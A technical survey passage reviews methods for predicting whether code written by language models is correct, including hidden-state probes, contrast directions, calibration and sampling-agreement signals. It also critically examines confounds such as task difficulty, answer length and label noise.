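Hidden states often indicate whether a generated program will pass its tests. This signal is already strong before the model has written any code, so much of it probably reflects how hard the task is for the model rather than whether a particular answer is right. Sun and colleagues' controller used hidden states to decide at a single token whether to stop or exit. Most other detectors of this kind assess whole programs, as CodeTD does using attention.

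### A fixed size per token

Many researchers prefer hidden states to attention because they take up much less space. In CodeLlama-7B, each of the 32 layers produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for each token. The model's 1,024 heads produce about 512 million attention weights for 1,000 tokens and about 2 billion for 2,000. A detector that uses only the last token's hidden state from one layer needs 4,096 numbers in both cases. Thomas Klassert's master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, leaves out attention weights for this reason.

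Unlike an attention map, a hidden state contains the information itself, but it doesn't show which earlier token that information came from.

### One layer and one token

The simplest design uses a single hidden state, from a layer and token that the researchers choose in advance. In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) had five code models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, write ten programs per task. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and DevEval, which has 1,825 tasks from existing software projects. In the main comparison, a small neural network predicted whether each program was correct from the last layer's hidden state at the last generated token. That state can carry information from the whole prompt and answer. Training the classifier takes about a minute, and classifying a program takes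 0.6 milliseconds.

When the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, the classifier judged 73% to 79% of standalone programs correctly. Classifiers based on CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two models that process only the finished code, scored 64% to 75%.

The classifier performed worse on HumanEval after training on MBPP. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of a detector that gives every program the more common label.

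| Model | HumanEval, classifier | HumanEval, constant label | DevEval, classifier | DevEval, constant label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 66 | 53 | 86 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 65 | 79 | 75 | 75 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 69 | 61 | 81 | 80 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 64 | 59 | 81 | 84 |
| Magicoder-7B | 56 | 73 | 77 | 76 |

For two of the five models, always answering "correct" would have been more accurate than the classifier on HumanEval. On DevEval, where most programs fail, the classifier is about as accurate as always answering "wrong". (The accuracy of always giving the same answer was calculated from all the generated programs, so it may be off by a few points for the programs in the test.) The classifier does find some of the working programs on DevEval, but they are too rare to raise its accuracy much. For CodeLlama-7B on DevEval, its F1 score, averaged over both classes in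 proportion to their size, was 0.79, compared with about 0.7 for always answering "wrong".

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which worked from the text of the code, correctly judged 93% to 97% of the HumanEval programs. HumanEval's solutions have been public since 2021, which may have helped. On DevEval it scored 70% to 87%, lower than the classifier for four of the five models, probably because it did not have access to the rest of each project.

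The most informative layer varied between models. For standalone tasks, it was layer 16 of 32 in CodeLlama-7B, layer 20 of 32 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and layer 28 of 32 in Magicoder. In the last layer, the final token of the code worked better than the first token or the end of the surrounding explanation. The classifier detected undefined names well (F1 of 0.86) but was weaker on out-of-range list index errors (0.73), which often depend on the input and occurred in only 19 cases.

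### Learning where to look

Since no layer or token is best for every model, some of the same researchers built a detector that learns which ones to use. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) describe this system, AutoProbe. It collects hidden states from regularly spaced layers at four tokens: the first and last of the whole response, and the first and last of the code within it. Each hidden state hᵢ then gets the weight

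αᵢ = exp(w·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w·hⱼ)

where w is a vector that AutoProbe learns together with its classifier. This is the softmax that attention heads also use. AutoProbe multiplies each state by its weight, combines the results into one vector and classifies that vector. Because the weights depend on the hidden states themselves, they can differ from program to program.

For MBPP programs generated by CodeGemma-7B, replacing equal weights with learned ones raised F1 from 0.69 to 0.76. Using every generated token instead of only four gave a lower F1, about 0.70, and increased memory use from 16.5 to as much as 300 gigabytes.

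Vu and colleagues tested six models with three definitions of correctness: passing the program's tests, running in Python without an error, and passing two security scanners. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models.

| Criterion and data | AutoProbe | Fixed layer and token | CodeT5+ | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes tests, HumanEval | 67.3 | 63.5 | 58.5 | 94.0 |
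| Passes tests, DevEval | 81.7 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 76.0 |
| Runs without error, DevEval | 66.5 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 59.5 |
| Passes security scanners | 87.3 | 79.0 | 80.8 | 60.7 |

Learned selection helps most with security, but the security labels come from two automatic scanners, Bandit and CodeQL. AutoProbe learned to predict the scanners' warnings, while o4-mini had to judge security without having seen how they label code. On HumanEval, AutoProbe beat the fixed design for four of the six models. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Magicoder, it was still less accurate than always giving the same answer.

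AutoProbe needs new training data for each model, although Vu and colleagues call it model-agnostic. When they trained it on two other models and tested it on CodeLlama-7B, its F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.52.

### The contrast direction

A classifier trained on many separate programs can use anything that differs between successes and failures, including the tasks. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to isolate correctness by comparing a right and a wrong program for the same task. They adapted a method from earlier research on truthfulness in text. The model reads a task and a program inside a short prompt, and the researchers record the hidden state of the last token. For each task i, they subtract one program's hidden state from the other's:

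dᵢ = ±(hᵢ,right − hᵢ,wrong)

The direction v is then the vector of length 1 that maximises

Σᵢ (v·(dᵢ − d̄))²

where d̄ is the average difference. This is the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. A new program with hidden state h gets the score v·h, and the sign of v is set so that right programs tend to score higher. The ± matters because the order of subtraction should vary between tasks. If it were always right minus wrong, subtracting d̄ would remove the very difference that all the pairs share.

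Suppose hidden states have only two numbers:

| Task | Right program | Wrong program | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 2) | (4, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 7) | (1, 6) | (2, 1) |

The tasks are far apart, but subtracting one program's numbers from the other's removes what the two programs for a task have in common. Reversing the order of subtraction for task 2 gives the differences (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Their average is zero and they lie on one line, so v points along (2, 1). If v is not rescaled to length 1, a program's score is twice its first number plus its second. The right programs score 14 and 13, and the wrong ones 9 and 8.

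For a new task, candidates at (9, 3) and (7, 2) would score 21 and 16, so the method would rank the first higher. Yet even the second scores higher than both correct programs in the table. The score can rank programs for one task, but it isn't enough on its own to tell whether a program works.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in a multiple-choice format. Each task had one right program and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. They computed the direction from only 15 HumanEval pairs or 46 BigCodeBench pairs, used the same number of other pairs to choose the best layer, and tested on the remaining tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks where each method chose the right program. "Stated confidence" is the score from the better of two ways of asking the model how correct the code is.

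| Model | HumanEval, token probability | HumanEval, stated confidence | HumanEval, contrast | BigCodeBench, token probability | BigCodeBench, stated confidence | BigCodeBench, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.3 | 40.6 | 49.3 | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36.8 | 7.0 | 60.7 | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.3 | 28.9 | 41.4 | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 36.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 |

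The contrast direction scores highest in every comparison, but token probability's scores of about 5% suggest a problem with the test. A signal unrelated to correctness would score about 25%. The right program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while other language models wrote all the wrong ones. Language models probably assign higher probability to code written by other language models, which would explain why token probability nearly always pointed to a wrong program. The contrast direction could also reflect this difference in authorship. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) instead computes the direction from passing and failing candidates for the same problem.

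In a second experiment, each model wrote ten programs per task and the methods ranked them, so authorship no longer revealed which programs were correct. This table gives the percentage of tasks where the top-ranked program worked.

| Model | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, token probability | HumanEval, contrast | BigCodeBench, random | BigCodeBench, token probability | BigCodeBench, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
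| Mistral-7B | 38.0 | 33.9 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.5 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 76.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

On BigCodeBench, the contrast direction did worse than random choice for all four models, as one would expect if it had mainly learned authorship. The numbers are small, though. Three stronger models had each failed all 367 tasks, and Mistral's 1.4% is only five tasks. On HumanEval, the direction clearly beat random choice only for Qwen, and its 85.1% there merely equals Qwen's success rate with a single, less random attempt.

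A direction computed from five artificial pairs did better on BigCodeBench, beating random choice for three of the four models. RankEF, a separate ranking model trained on test results, beat the original direction there for all four, but took 162 hours of GPU time to build, compared with about four seconds for a direction. Few of the differences in this experiment were statistically significant. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues leave open whether the signal reflects an understanding of the code's logic or superficial patterns that accompany correct code.

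### Newer models and longer sequences

In a thesis, Klassert tested whether a detector improves when it receives more of the hidden states. He used four models from 2025: Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron-3-Nano and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in BigCodeBench and in LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 problems from programming competitions. Klassert kept all programs for the same problem in the same data split.

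A probe on a single token reached a ROC-AUC of about 90% on LiveCodeBench. The type of classifier made little difference. For the last code token of Qwen3-Coder's programs, boosted decision trees scored 90.3% and a network with two hidden layers scored 90.6%.

Klassert also combined tokens from the beginning and end of the response, and trained an LSTM that processed the hidden states of all the code tokens in order. Other versions kept only line breaks, or only tokens where the model was uncertain. None of these gave a consistent improvement. The last token's hidden state can already draw on everything before it, so it may contain most of what the longer sequence would add.

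Results were weaker on BigCodeBench with short instructions than on LiveCodeBench. Probes could transfer between benchmarks, subject areas and token positions, but they often lost accuracy, and the size of the loss varied with the setting.

The thesis's highest F1 score, 0.96, is only 0.03 above what labelling every program correct would score, because 87.5% of the LiveCodeBench programs that Nemotron completed were correct. These figures exclude responses without a usable program, which made up nearly half of Nemotron's responses. Many of those reached the 4,000-token limit while the model was still reasoning.

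### A prediction before any code exists

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct would solve a coding task at the first attempt. The probe used one hidden state, taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The model solved 178 of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and the probe predicted success with a ROC-AUC of 88.1%, averaged over 50 random training/test splits.

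Longer prompts often describe harder problems, so the probe could have been measuring length. Prompt length alone gave a ROC-AUC of 65.7%, and more flexible models of length did no better. Di Cicco therefore removed the linear effect of length from each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers. For example, if one number is typically 0.5 plus 0.001 per prompt token, its expected value for an 800-token prompt is 1.3. If the actual value is 1.5, the probe receives only the remaining 0.2. After this correction, its ROC-AUC was still 84.2%.

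Length is only one sign of difficulty. A prompt also contains information about the kind of problem, the size of the inputs and perhaps the competition it came from, and the correction removes little of this. The published margin of error (±0.8 points for the uncorrected probe) is also too narrow, because all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks.

### The difficulty of the task or the correctness of the answer

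The hidden state of the last prompt token, like the prompt's self-attention in CodeTD, is the same for every attempt at a task, so it can't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

A detector that only estimates task difficulty can have a high ROC-AUC. Suppose a model solves task A in nine of ten attempts and task B in one of ten. The detector gives every attempt at A the same high score and every attempt at B the same low score, without looking at the programs. Pairing each of the ten correct programs with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the correct program is for A and the incorrect one is for B, so the detector ranks them correctly. It ties on the 18 pairs within the same task and ranks one pair incorrectly. With ties counting half, its ROC-AUC is 90%, although it can't distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same task.

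Klassert's results suggest that much of the real signal is of this kind. On LiveCodeBench, the two-layer network reached a ROC-AUC of 86.4% using the first token of Qwen3-Coder's response and 90.6% using the last code token. Chance is 50%, so about nine tenths of the signal was present before the model had written any code. The remaining four points may come from the program itself.

Di Cicco's model also solved only 20 of the 266 tasks it had initially failed, even with the error message and up to four more attempts at each. For this model and these tasks, success depended mostly on the task, so estimating difficulty well was nearly the same as predicting correctness.

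Bui and colleagues found that their classifier did better on easy and hard HumanEval tasks than on medium ones. Its F1 score was about 0.60 on medium tasks, compared with 0.75 on easy ones. They suggest that the model's confidence is less distinct on medium tasks. But a classifier that mainly detected difficulty would show the same pattern, because medium tasks produce a mixture of right and wrong programs. As with CodeTD, relying on difficulty could also raise the classifier's results across programming languages, because every language had the same HumanEval problems.

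Comparing programs written for the same task removes the effect of task difficulty. When Bui and colleagues selected the program that their classifier rated highest, the share of working programs rose by 4 to 6 percentage points if the classifier was trained and tested on the same benchmark, for example from 51% to 57% for CodeLlama-7B. The gain was only 1 or 2 points when the classifier was trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval. The hidden states seem to contain some information about whether a particular program is correct, though much less than the scores on mixed tasks suggest. CodeTD's gains on HumanEval were mostly larger, but it had 25 programs to choose from.

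An estimate of difficulty is still useful because a coding assistant could pass a task to a larger model, or ask the programmer for more detail, before generating code that would probably fail.

### Finding the faulty line

To train a detector for single faulty lines, Klassert needed examples of them. For the thesis, Klassert had Nemotron try to repair LiveCodeBench programs by Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B that had failed the tests, changing as little as possible. Nemotron had up to four attempts per program, and if one passed the tests, the lines it had changed were labeled faulty. In a manual check of 100 examples, nearly 90% of the labels matched the actual bug. The labeled set excludes programs that Nemotron could not repair, which were probably the most badly broken.

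For programs already known to be wrong, the detector's three most suspicious lines included a faulty one 81% of the time in the best setting. Random choice would also do fairly well. In Qwen3-Coder's repaired programs, 42% of the lines counted as faulty, because Nemotron often rewrote large parts of the code. The published counts imply that about 770 of these programs had one to three faulty lines and about 1,160 had more, averaging 15 faulty lines out of 24. Three random lines would therefore include a faulty one in roughly 60% of Qwen3-Coder's programs and about 40% of GPT-OSS-20B's.

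The task is much harder when the data also includes working programs. In Qwen3-Coder's data with only small bugs, 1.2% of the lines were faulty. Even a detector that correctly classified 90% of faulty lines and 90% of sound lines would give about nine false alarms for every faulty line it caught. Klassert therefore recommends first checking whether the program as a whole is likely to be wrong, and ranking its lines only if it is.

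PtTrust, an earlier system that the thesis describes, uses only the hidden state of each line break. This greatly reduces the data and fits the finding that code models store a summary of each line in its line break. But PtTrust misses any sign of an error that appears only at other tokens.

*CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang and colleagues, 2025) trains CodeBERT and three similar models, separate from the code generator, to detect faulty AI-generated code. It then uses a probe to reconstruct the program's syntax tree from the detector's hidden states. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, the probe predicts the depth and type of their closest shared parent in the tree. CoHalLo assembles a tree from these predictions and compares it with the parser's tree to identify the syntax that mattered most to the detector. It then ranks the lines that contain this syntax.

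CoHalLo ranked a faulty line first in 42.5% of cases, in the top three in 61.5%, and in the top ten in 83.3%. These scores are not comparable with Klassert's because Jia and colleagues used their own hand-labelled collection of faulty programs. CoHalLo can check code from a model whose internals are secret, but it reveals nothing about that model's hidden states. It also depends on the assumption that the detector relied on the syntax the probe can recover.

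### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model can't yet use. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *From Brewing into Resolution*, using short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. A program might start with `x = 2` and add 1 three times in a loop, so the correct answer is 5. At every layer, the researchers tested whether a linear probe could read the correct digit from the last token's hidden state.

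They then tested whether the model's remaining layers could use the same hidden state. They ran the model again on a prompt with the question but not the program, and replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from the original run. If the remaining layers produced the answer, 5, the hidden state already held it in a form the model could use. Because some digits are more likely by default, the researchers subtracted each digit's score on the question-only prompt without the replacement.

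In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the answer became usable an average of 10.7 layers (about 38% of the model's depth) after a probe could first read it. Across 16 models, the average gap was between 24% and 42% of model depth. In some cases, later layers changed the answer after it became usable, so the model still gave a wrong output.

The size of the gap depends partly on how Chen and colleagues defined it. They counted an answer as usable only at a layer where the probe was also right. The gap could therefore never be negative, even though the probe was the later of the two in about a quarter of cases. The remaining layers might also have needed the program that the researchers had removed. Lucky guesses by the probe are a less likely explanation for the gap, because the main results held when an answer had to be right for two or three layers in a row.

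These experiments concern answers to small calculations rather than the correctness of generated programs, but the same caution applies to correctness probes. A model could represent a task as a long graph problem without representing that its solution will fail. A probe trained on past results could learn that the model usually fails at such problems and predict the failure from the topic alone.

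Changing a correctness signal in a model's hidden states could test whether the model uses it. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used their hidden-state direction only to score programs, but Tahimic and Cheng changed a feature linked to correct programs. Strengthening that feature broke more programs than it fixed.

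## Do internal signals beat simpler measures, and do they hold on new data?

Internal signals usually beat token probability when a detector's training and test data come from the same source. On unfamiliar code they lose much of that lead, and comparing several of the model's answers can work better. An internal signal is worth using only if it adds information beyond the model's output, and does so on code unlike the code used to build the detector. Katzy and colleagues did not compare AP-MAE with token probability. CodeTD easily beat token probability on familiar benchmarks, but only tied with it when trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval.

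### Calibration

A token probability is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. A signal can rank completions well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose half of a model's completions are right, and it gives 0.99 to all the right ones and 0.98 to all the wrong ones. Its ROC-AUC is 100%, but a programmer who read these numbers as probabilities of being correct would expect almost no errors. A model that gave every completion 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on the same data, but its scores would not separate right completions from wrong ones.

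For longer completions, researchers either average the token probabilities or multiply them. The product is the model's probability of writing that exact line. It may underestimate functional correctness, because a line can differ from the original and still pass its tests.

Spiess and colleagues found that Codex, an early OpenAI code model, was well calibrated for single tokens judged by exact match, which is close to what its training rewards. It was poorly calibrated for whole lines judged by tests. Among line completions with an average token probability above 0.9, only 52% passed, far below the 90% or more that good calibration would imply. But only about 30% of all completions passed, so the probability carries some information about correctness.

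The study evaluated each signal with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). GPT-3.5 got 33% of lines right, so always predicting 0.33 would give a Brier score of 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.22. The skill score is the share of this error that a signal removes, so a signal with a Brier score of 0.20 has a skill score of about 0.09. The German weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

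On lines generated by GPT-3.5, the average token probability had a skill of −0.87, much worse than always predicting 0.33, and the product of the token probabilities had a skill of −0.03. Spiess and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a two-parameter curve from raw scores to success rates. This raised the skill to 0.08 for the average and 0.07 for the product.

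Asking GPT-3.5 whether its own code was correct produced predictions with no skill, even after rescaling. Adding five similar completions, marked as right or wrong, to the prompt raised the skill to 0.15, but adding five random examples did not help.

Rescaling can fail badly on a new task. When Spiess and colleagues fitted the rescaling to line completions and applied it to whole functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

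Many papers instead report expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A detector that always gives the overall success rate has an error of zero, but it can't distinguish correct code from incorrect code. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports a similar case for the security of generated code. Token probabilities had an error of about 0.80. A score based on sampling had an error near zero, but it gave every answer to the same prompt the same confidence.

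### Agreement between several answers

When a model has high confidence in a solution, the programs it generates over repeated attempts should behave alike. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Functional Entropy* with five OpenAI and Google models on 1,711 problems. For each problem, each model generated one main answer and ten more for comparison, and a language model judged which programs would give the same outputs. Functional entropy is zero if all eleven behave alike and rises as they split into more groups.

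The table gives the range of ROC-AUC scores across the five models, in percent.

| Signal | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 70.5–78.3 | 59.9–70.5 | 60.2–67.9 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the code is correct | 75.2–83.0 | 52.9–68.7 | 64.7–81.8 |
| Stated confidence | 59.7–79.5 | 54.8–62.3 | 53.5–73.9 |
| Functional entropy | 82.9–85.9 | 62.8–70.1 | 67.4–84.0 |

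Functional entropy does best in Python, but no signal is strong in Java. The researchers suggest that Java's fixed boilerplate makes the sampled programs too similar.

Bouchard and colleagues did not test internal signals. Klassert's probes scored about 90% on the same Python benchmark, but with different models. *Functional Entropy* also scores only one answer per problem, so a signal that tracked just the problem's difficulty could do equally well.

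### Probes and output signals on the same lines

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, compared internal signals with simpler measures. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B attempt problems from four collections and used about 1,360 problems for each model. When a program failed its tests, they had two stronger models search for the smallest repair that would pass, and they counted the changed lines as wrong. If neither found one, they compared the program with a reference solution where one existed.

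The probes used hidden states from a Qwen model with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters as it processed the finished code. The sampling method measured how many of a line's tokens reappeared in five new answers. The table gives the ROC-AUC, in percent, for single lines. The last two columns cover only RepoCod, a set of tasks from popular GitHub projects, with probes trained on the other three collections.

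| Signal | All collections, GPT-4o | All collections, Qwen | RepoCod, GPT-4o | RepoCod, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 61 | 55 | 63 | 58 |
| Five new answers | 72 | 72 | 75 | 71 |
| Stated confidence | 75 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Probe, 0.5 billion | 76 | 82 | 66 | 63 |
| Probe, 7 billion | 78 | 83 | 63 | 57 |

The probes perform best when the training and test data both include all four collections. On RepoCod, they perform much worse than the measure based on five new answers, and the larger probe is no better than token probability.

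Some of the lead on the mixed data may come from recognising which collection a line comes from. GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in one collection and 24% of those in RepoCod, so a probe could do fairly well just by giving RepoCod lines low scores. That advantage disappears when all the test lines come from RepoCod. RepoCod's labels are also rougher, because more than half of GPT-4o's repaired programs there relied on the reference solution, and an average of 64% of tokens in those programs counted as wrong.

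The small probe scored 82% on Qwen's own code, compared with 83% for the large one. Most of the signal is therefore available to a much smaller model that reads the code afterwards. Similarly, Magicoder's attention worked on programs written by other models.

### One signal, 576 configurations

The contrast direction in hidden states beat token probability in its first test, but that test used only one way of computing it. In August 2026, Ribeiro and colleagues published a study of how much the result depended on such choices. They kept the same four models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the same task of picking the right program out of four, where guessing scores 25%. They varied:

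- the method, either the first principal component or the average hidden state of right programs minus that of wrong ones
- the hidden state, taken from the last token or averaged over the tokens of the response
- the prompt, which either showed only the task and the code or also drew attention to correctness
- the programs used to compute the direction

Combined with four models and two benchmarks, this gave 576 configurations.

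In the two-task example from the previous section, the right programs average (4.5, 4.5) and the wrong ones average (2.5, 3.5), so the difference is (2, 1), the same direction as before. On real data, the principal component and the difference of averages can point in different directions. If right and wrong programs differ mostly in length, and the size of that difference varies, the principal component may reflect length instead of correctness. The difference of averages includes every systematic difference between right and wrong programs, even irrelevant ones.

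The original configuration picked the right BigCodeBench program 40% to 43% of the time. A configuration that combined the difference of averages, hidden states averaged over the response, and a plain prompt did so 71% to 77% of the time. But on HumanEval, the same method scored lower with hidden states averaged over the response (50% to 64%) than with the last token's (65% to 75%). Of the three settings, only the difference of averages was generally better on both benchmarks.

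Even the 77% may partly reflect writing style, because only the right programs were reference solutions, as in the first study.

The next table shows the percentage of right choices when the researchers computed the direction from different programs. The percentages are averaged over models, prompts and the two kinds of hidden state, and all use the difference of averages method. "Chosen" is the layer the researchers picked using separate examples from the same source as the direction, and "best" is the layer that scored highest on the test.

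| Source of the direction | BigCodeBench, chosen | BigCodeBench, best | HumanEval, chosen | HumanEval, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 56.7 | 61.6 | 52.8 | 61.7 |
| MBPP with extra tests | 35.2 | 49.2 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| Tasks written by a language model | 21.5 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 53.3 |
| The same benchmark, single-fault programs | 19.6 | 36.8 | 47.6 | 57.3 |

On BigCodeBench, a direction from the artificial tasks did no better than guessing. HumanEval was less sensitive to the source.

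The last row comes from an attempt to isolate correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues made small changes to correct programs, such as replacing `+` with `-` or `and` with `or`, and kept the versions that failed their tests, so the programs in each pair differed only in the fault. A direction computed from these pairs separated correct from faulty programs in new pairs with an accuracy of 83.3% on BigCodeBench and 71.6% on HumanEval. However, it did worse than guessing when used to choose among BigCodeBench's ordinary candidates.

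The researchers conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging an independent attempt. Style could also explain part of the drop, because a damaged copy keeps the style of the reference solution, so the direction could not use authorship to tell the two apart. But accuracy on BigCodeBench was still only 19.0% when a Qwen model rewrote the faulty programs with the same faults, which made their authorship differ again. This counts against the style explanation, although the rewrites started from the reference solution and so may not closely resemble independent attempts.

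The study did not repeat the comparison with token probability, so it does not show whether a direction taken from one benchmark would beat token probability on another.

### How a detector can look better than it is

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so a complicated detector may mainly measure length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found this in question answering. Eigenscore, which compares the hidden states of several answers, correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89 for the two models tested. For one of them, answer length alone had an average ROC-AUC of 69.3%, compared with 69.4% for Eigenscore. Length seems less useful for code, where it did no better than chance on GPT-3.5's line completions and scored far below CodeTD on HumanEval.

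The simplest control is to report how well length alone predicts correctness. Another is to test the detector on answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a hidden-state detector, which scored more than 95% in each of four length groups but 86.5% on the longest tenth of outputs (only 31 examples). In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), an attention-based score was no better than guessing on the shortest fifth of one model's responses but reached 77% on longer ones. A second model showed no such trend.

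Researchers can also check whether confidence still varies with length among answers that are equally correct. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a Llama model's answers to factual questions. With correctness held constant, the correlation between confidence and length weakened from −0.16 to −0.02 on one dataset, so correctness accounted for nearly all of it. On another dataset, it weakened only from −0.23 to −0.18.

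The control for task difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same problem, as when CodeTD chose among 25 programs.

Splitting the data at random causes a related error. If each problem has 25 programs and the data is split into five parts, one of them for testing, a test program would have about 19 others for the same problem in the training data. Keeping all programs for a problem in the same part, including versions in other languages, prevents this. The training and test problems would still share a style, so a stricter test is to hold out a whole benchmark, as Gros and Devanbu did with RepoCod.

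Choosing the best head or layer after seeing the test results also inflates a score. If 1,024 heads carried no information and researchers tested each on 200 balanced examples, the best would be about 61% accurate by luck, assuming the heads are independent. In the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, choosing the best layer in hindsight would have raised the 21.5% from artificial tasks to 40.5%, which looks like a real signal. Choosing on separate data helps only if that data resembles the test data. When the layer was chosen on BigCodeBench examples instead of single-fault programs, the single-fault direction's score rose from 19.6% to 32.9%.

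Wrong labels can raise or lower a detector's score. If tests mislabelled a random 10% of a balanced set, even a perfect detector would have a ROC-AUC of only 90%. Systematic mistakes are worse because a detector can learn them. An earlier check of the 50 Python projects that Spiess and colleagues used found that about 7% of tests failed, but 31 projects had no failures. A detector could raise its score by recognising the projects with unreliable tests. Rerunning tests, adding more of them and reading a sample of programs by hand all help catch wrong labels.

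Labels based on similarity have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L labels with GPT-4o-mini's judgements and found that the judgements agreed much better with human annotators. On one dataset, a detector based on token probabilities had a ROC-AUC of 85.2% measured against the ROUGE-L labels and 58.4% measured against the judgements. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores even when they are right, which inflates the scores of detectors that respond to length.

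### Access, storage and labels

Only people with a model's weights can read its attention maps and hidden states. For a closed model, others can run the finished code through a small open model, as Gros and Devanbu did for code from GPT-4o. Some companies also withhold token probabilities. Comparing several answers needs only the text, but the model has to generate more code. Bouchard and colleagues found that five extra answers gave most of the benefit of ten.

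A probe on the model's own hidden states adds little delay. Attention maps need far more storage than hidden states. If CodeLlama-7B generated 25 programs of 1,000 tokens for each HumanEval problem, the maps would take up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per attention weight. Researchers can extract the features they need and discard the maps, but they have to run the model again if they later want different features.

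Probes also need labelled examples, usually new ones for each model. In experiments by Spiess and colleagues, Platt scaling needed more than 64 examples before it helped. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train a probe on text tasks. But their probes mostly predicted things like whether a model would refuse a request, which can be seen from the output. The probes failed to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Labels for code correctness require tests or careful review, and labels for single lines also require repairs to the code.

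### Stronger models

The largest models in the CodeTD experiments had about 34 billion parameters, and Ribeiro and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion. These models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and it is uncertain how the results would carry over to those. Ashok and May's probes improved as models grew, but that result comes from text tasks and fairly small models.

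Some output signals can predict correctness less well as models improve. In the Python tests by Bouchard and colleagues, token probability averaged over the whole program had a ROC-AUC of 76.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which solved 67% of the problems, but only 58.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 91%. The ROC-AUC of the lowest token probability fell only slightly, from 78.3% to 76.2%, as did that of functional entropy, from 85.7% to 82.9%. Comparing an internal signal only with the average would therefore overstate its value for the stronger model.

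Labelling also gets harder for the strongest model, because Gros and Devanbu used more capable models to repair failed programs, and no model is more capable than the strongest. They suggest paying human experts instead, since about 1,000 labelled problems gave promising results.
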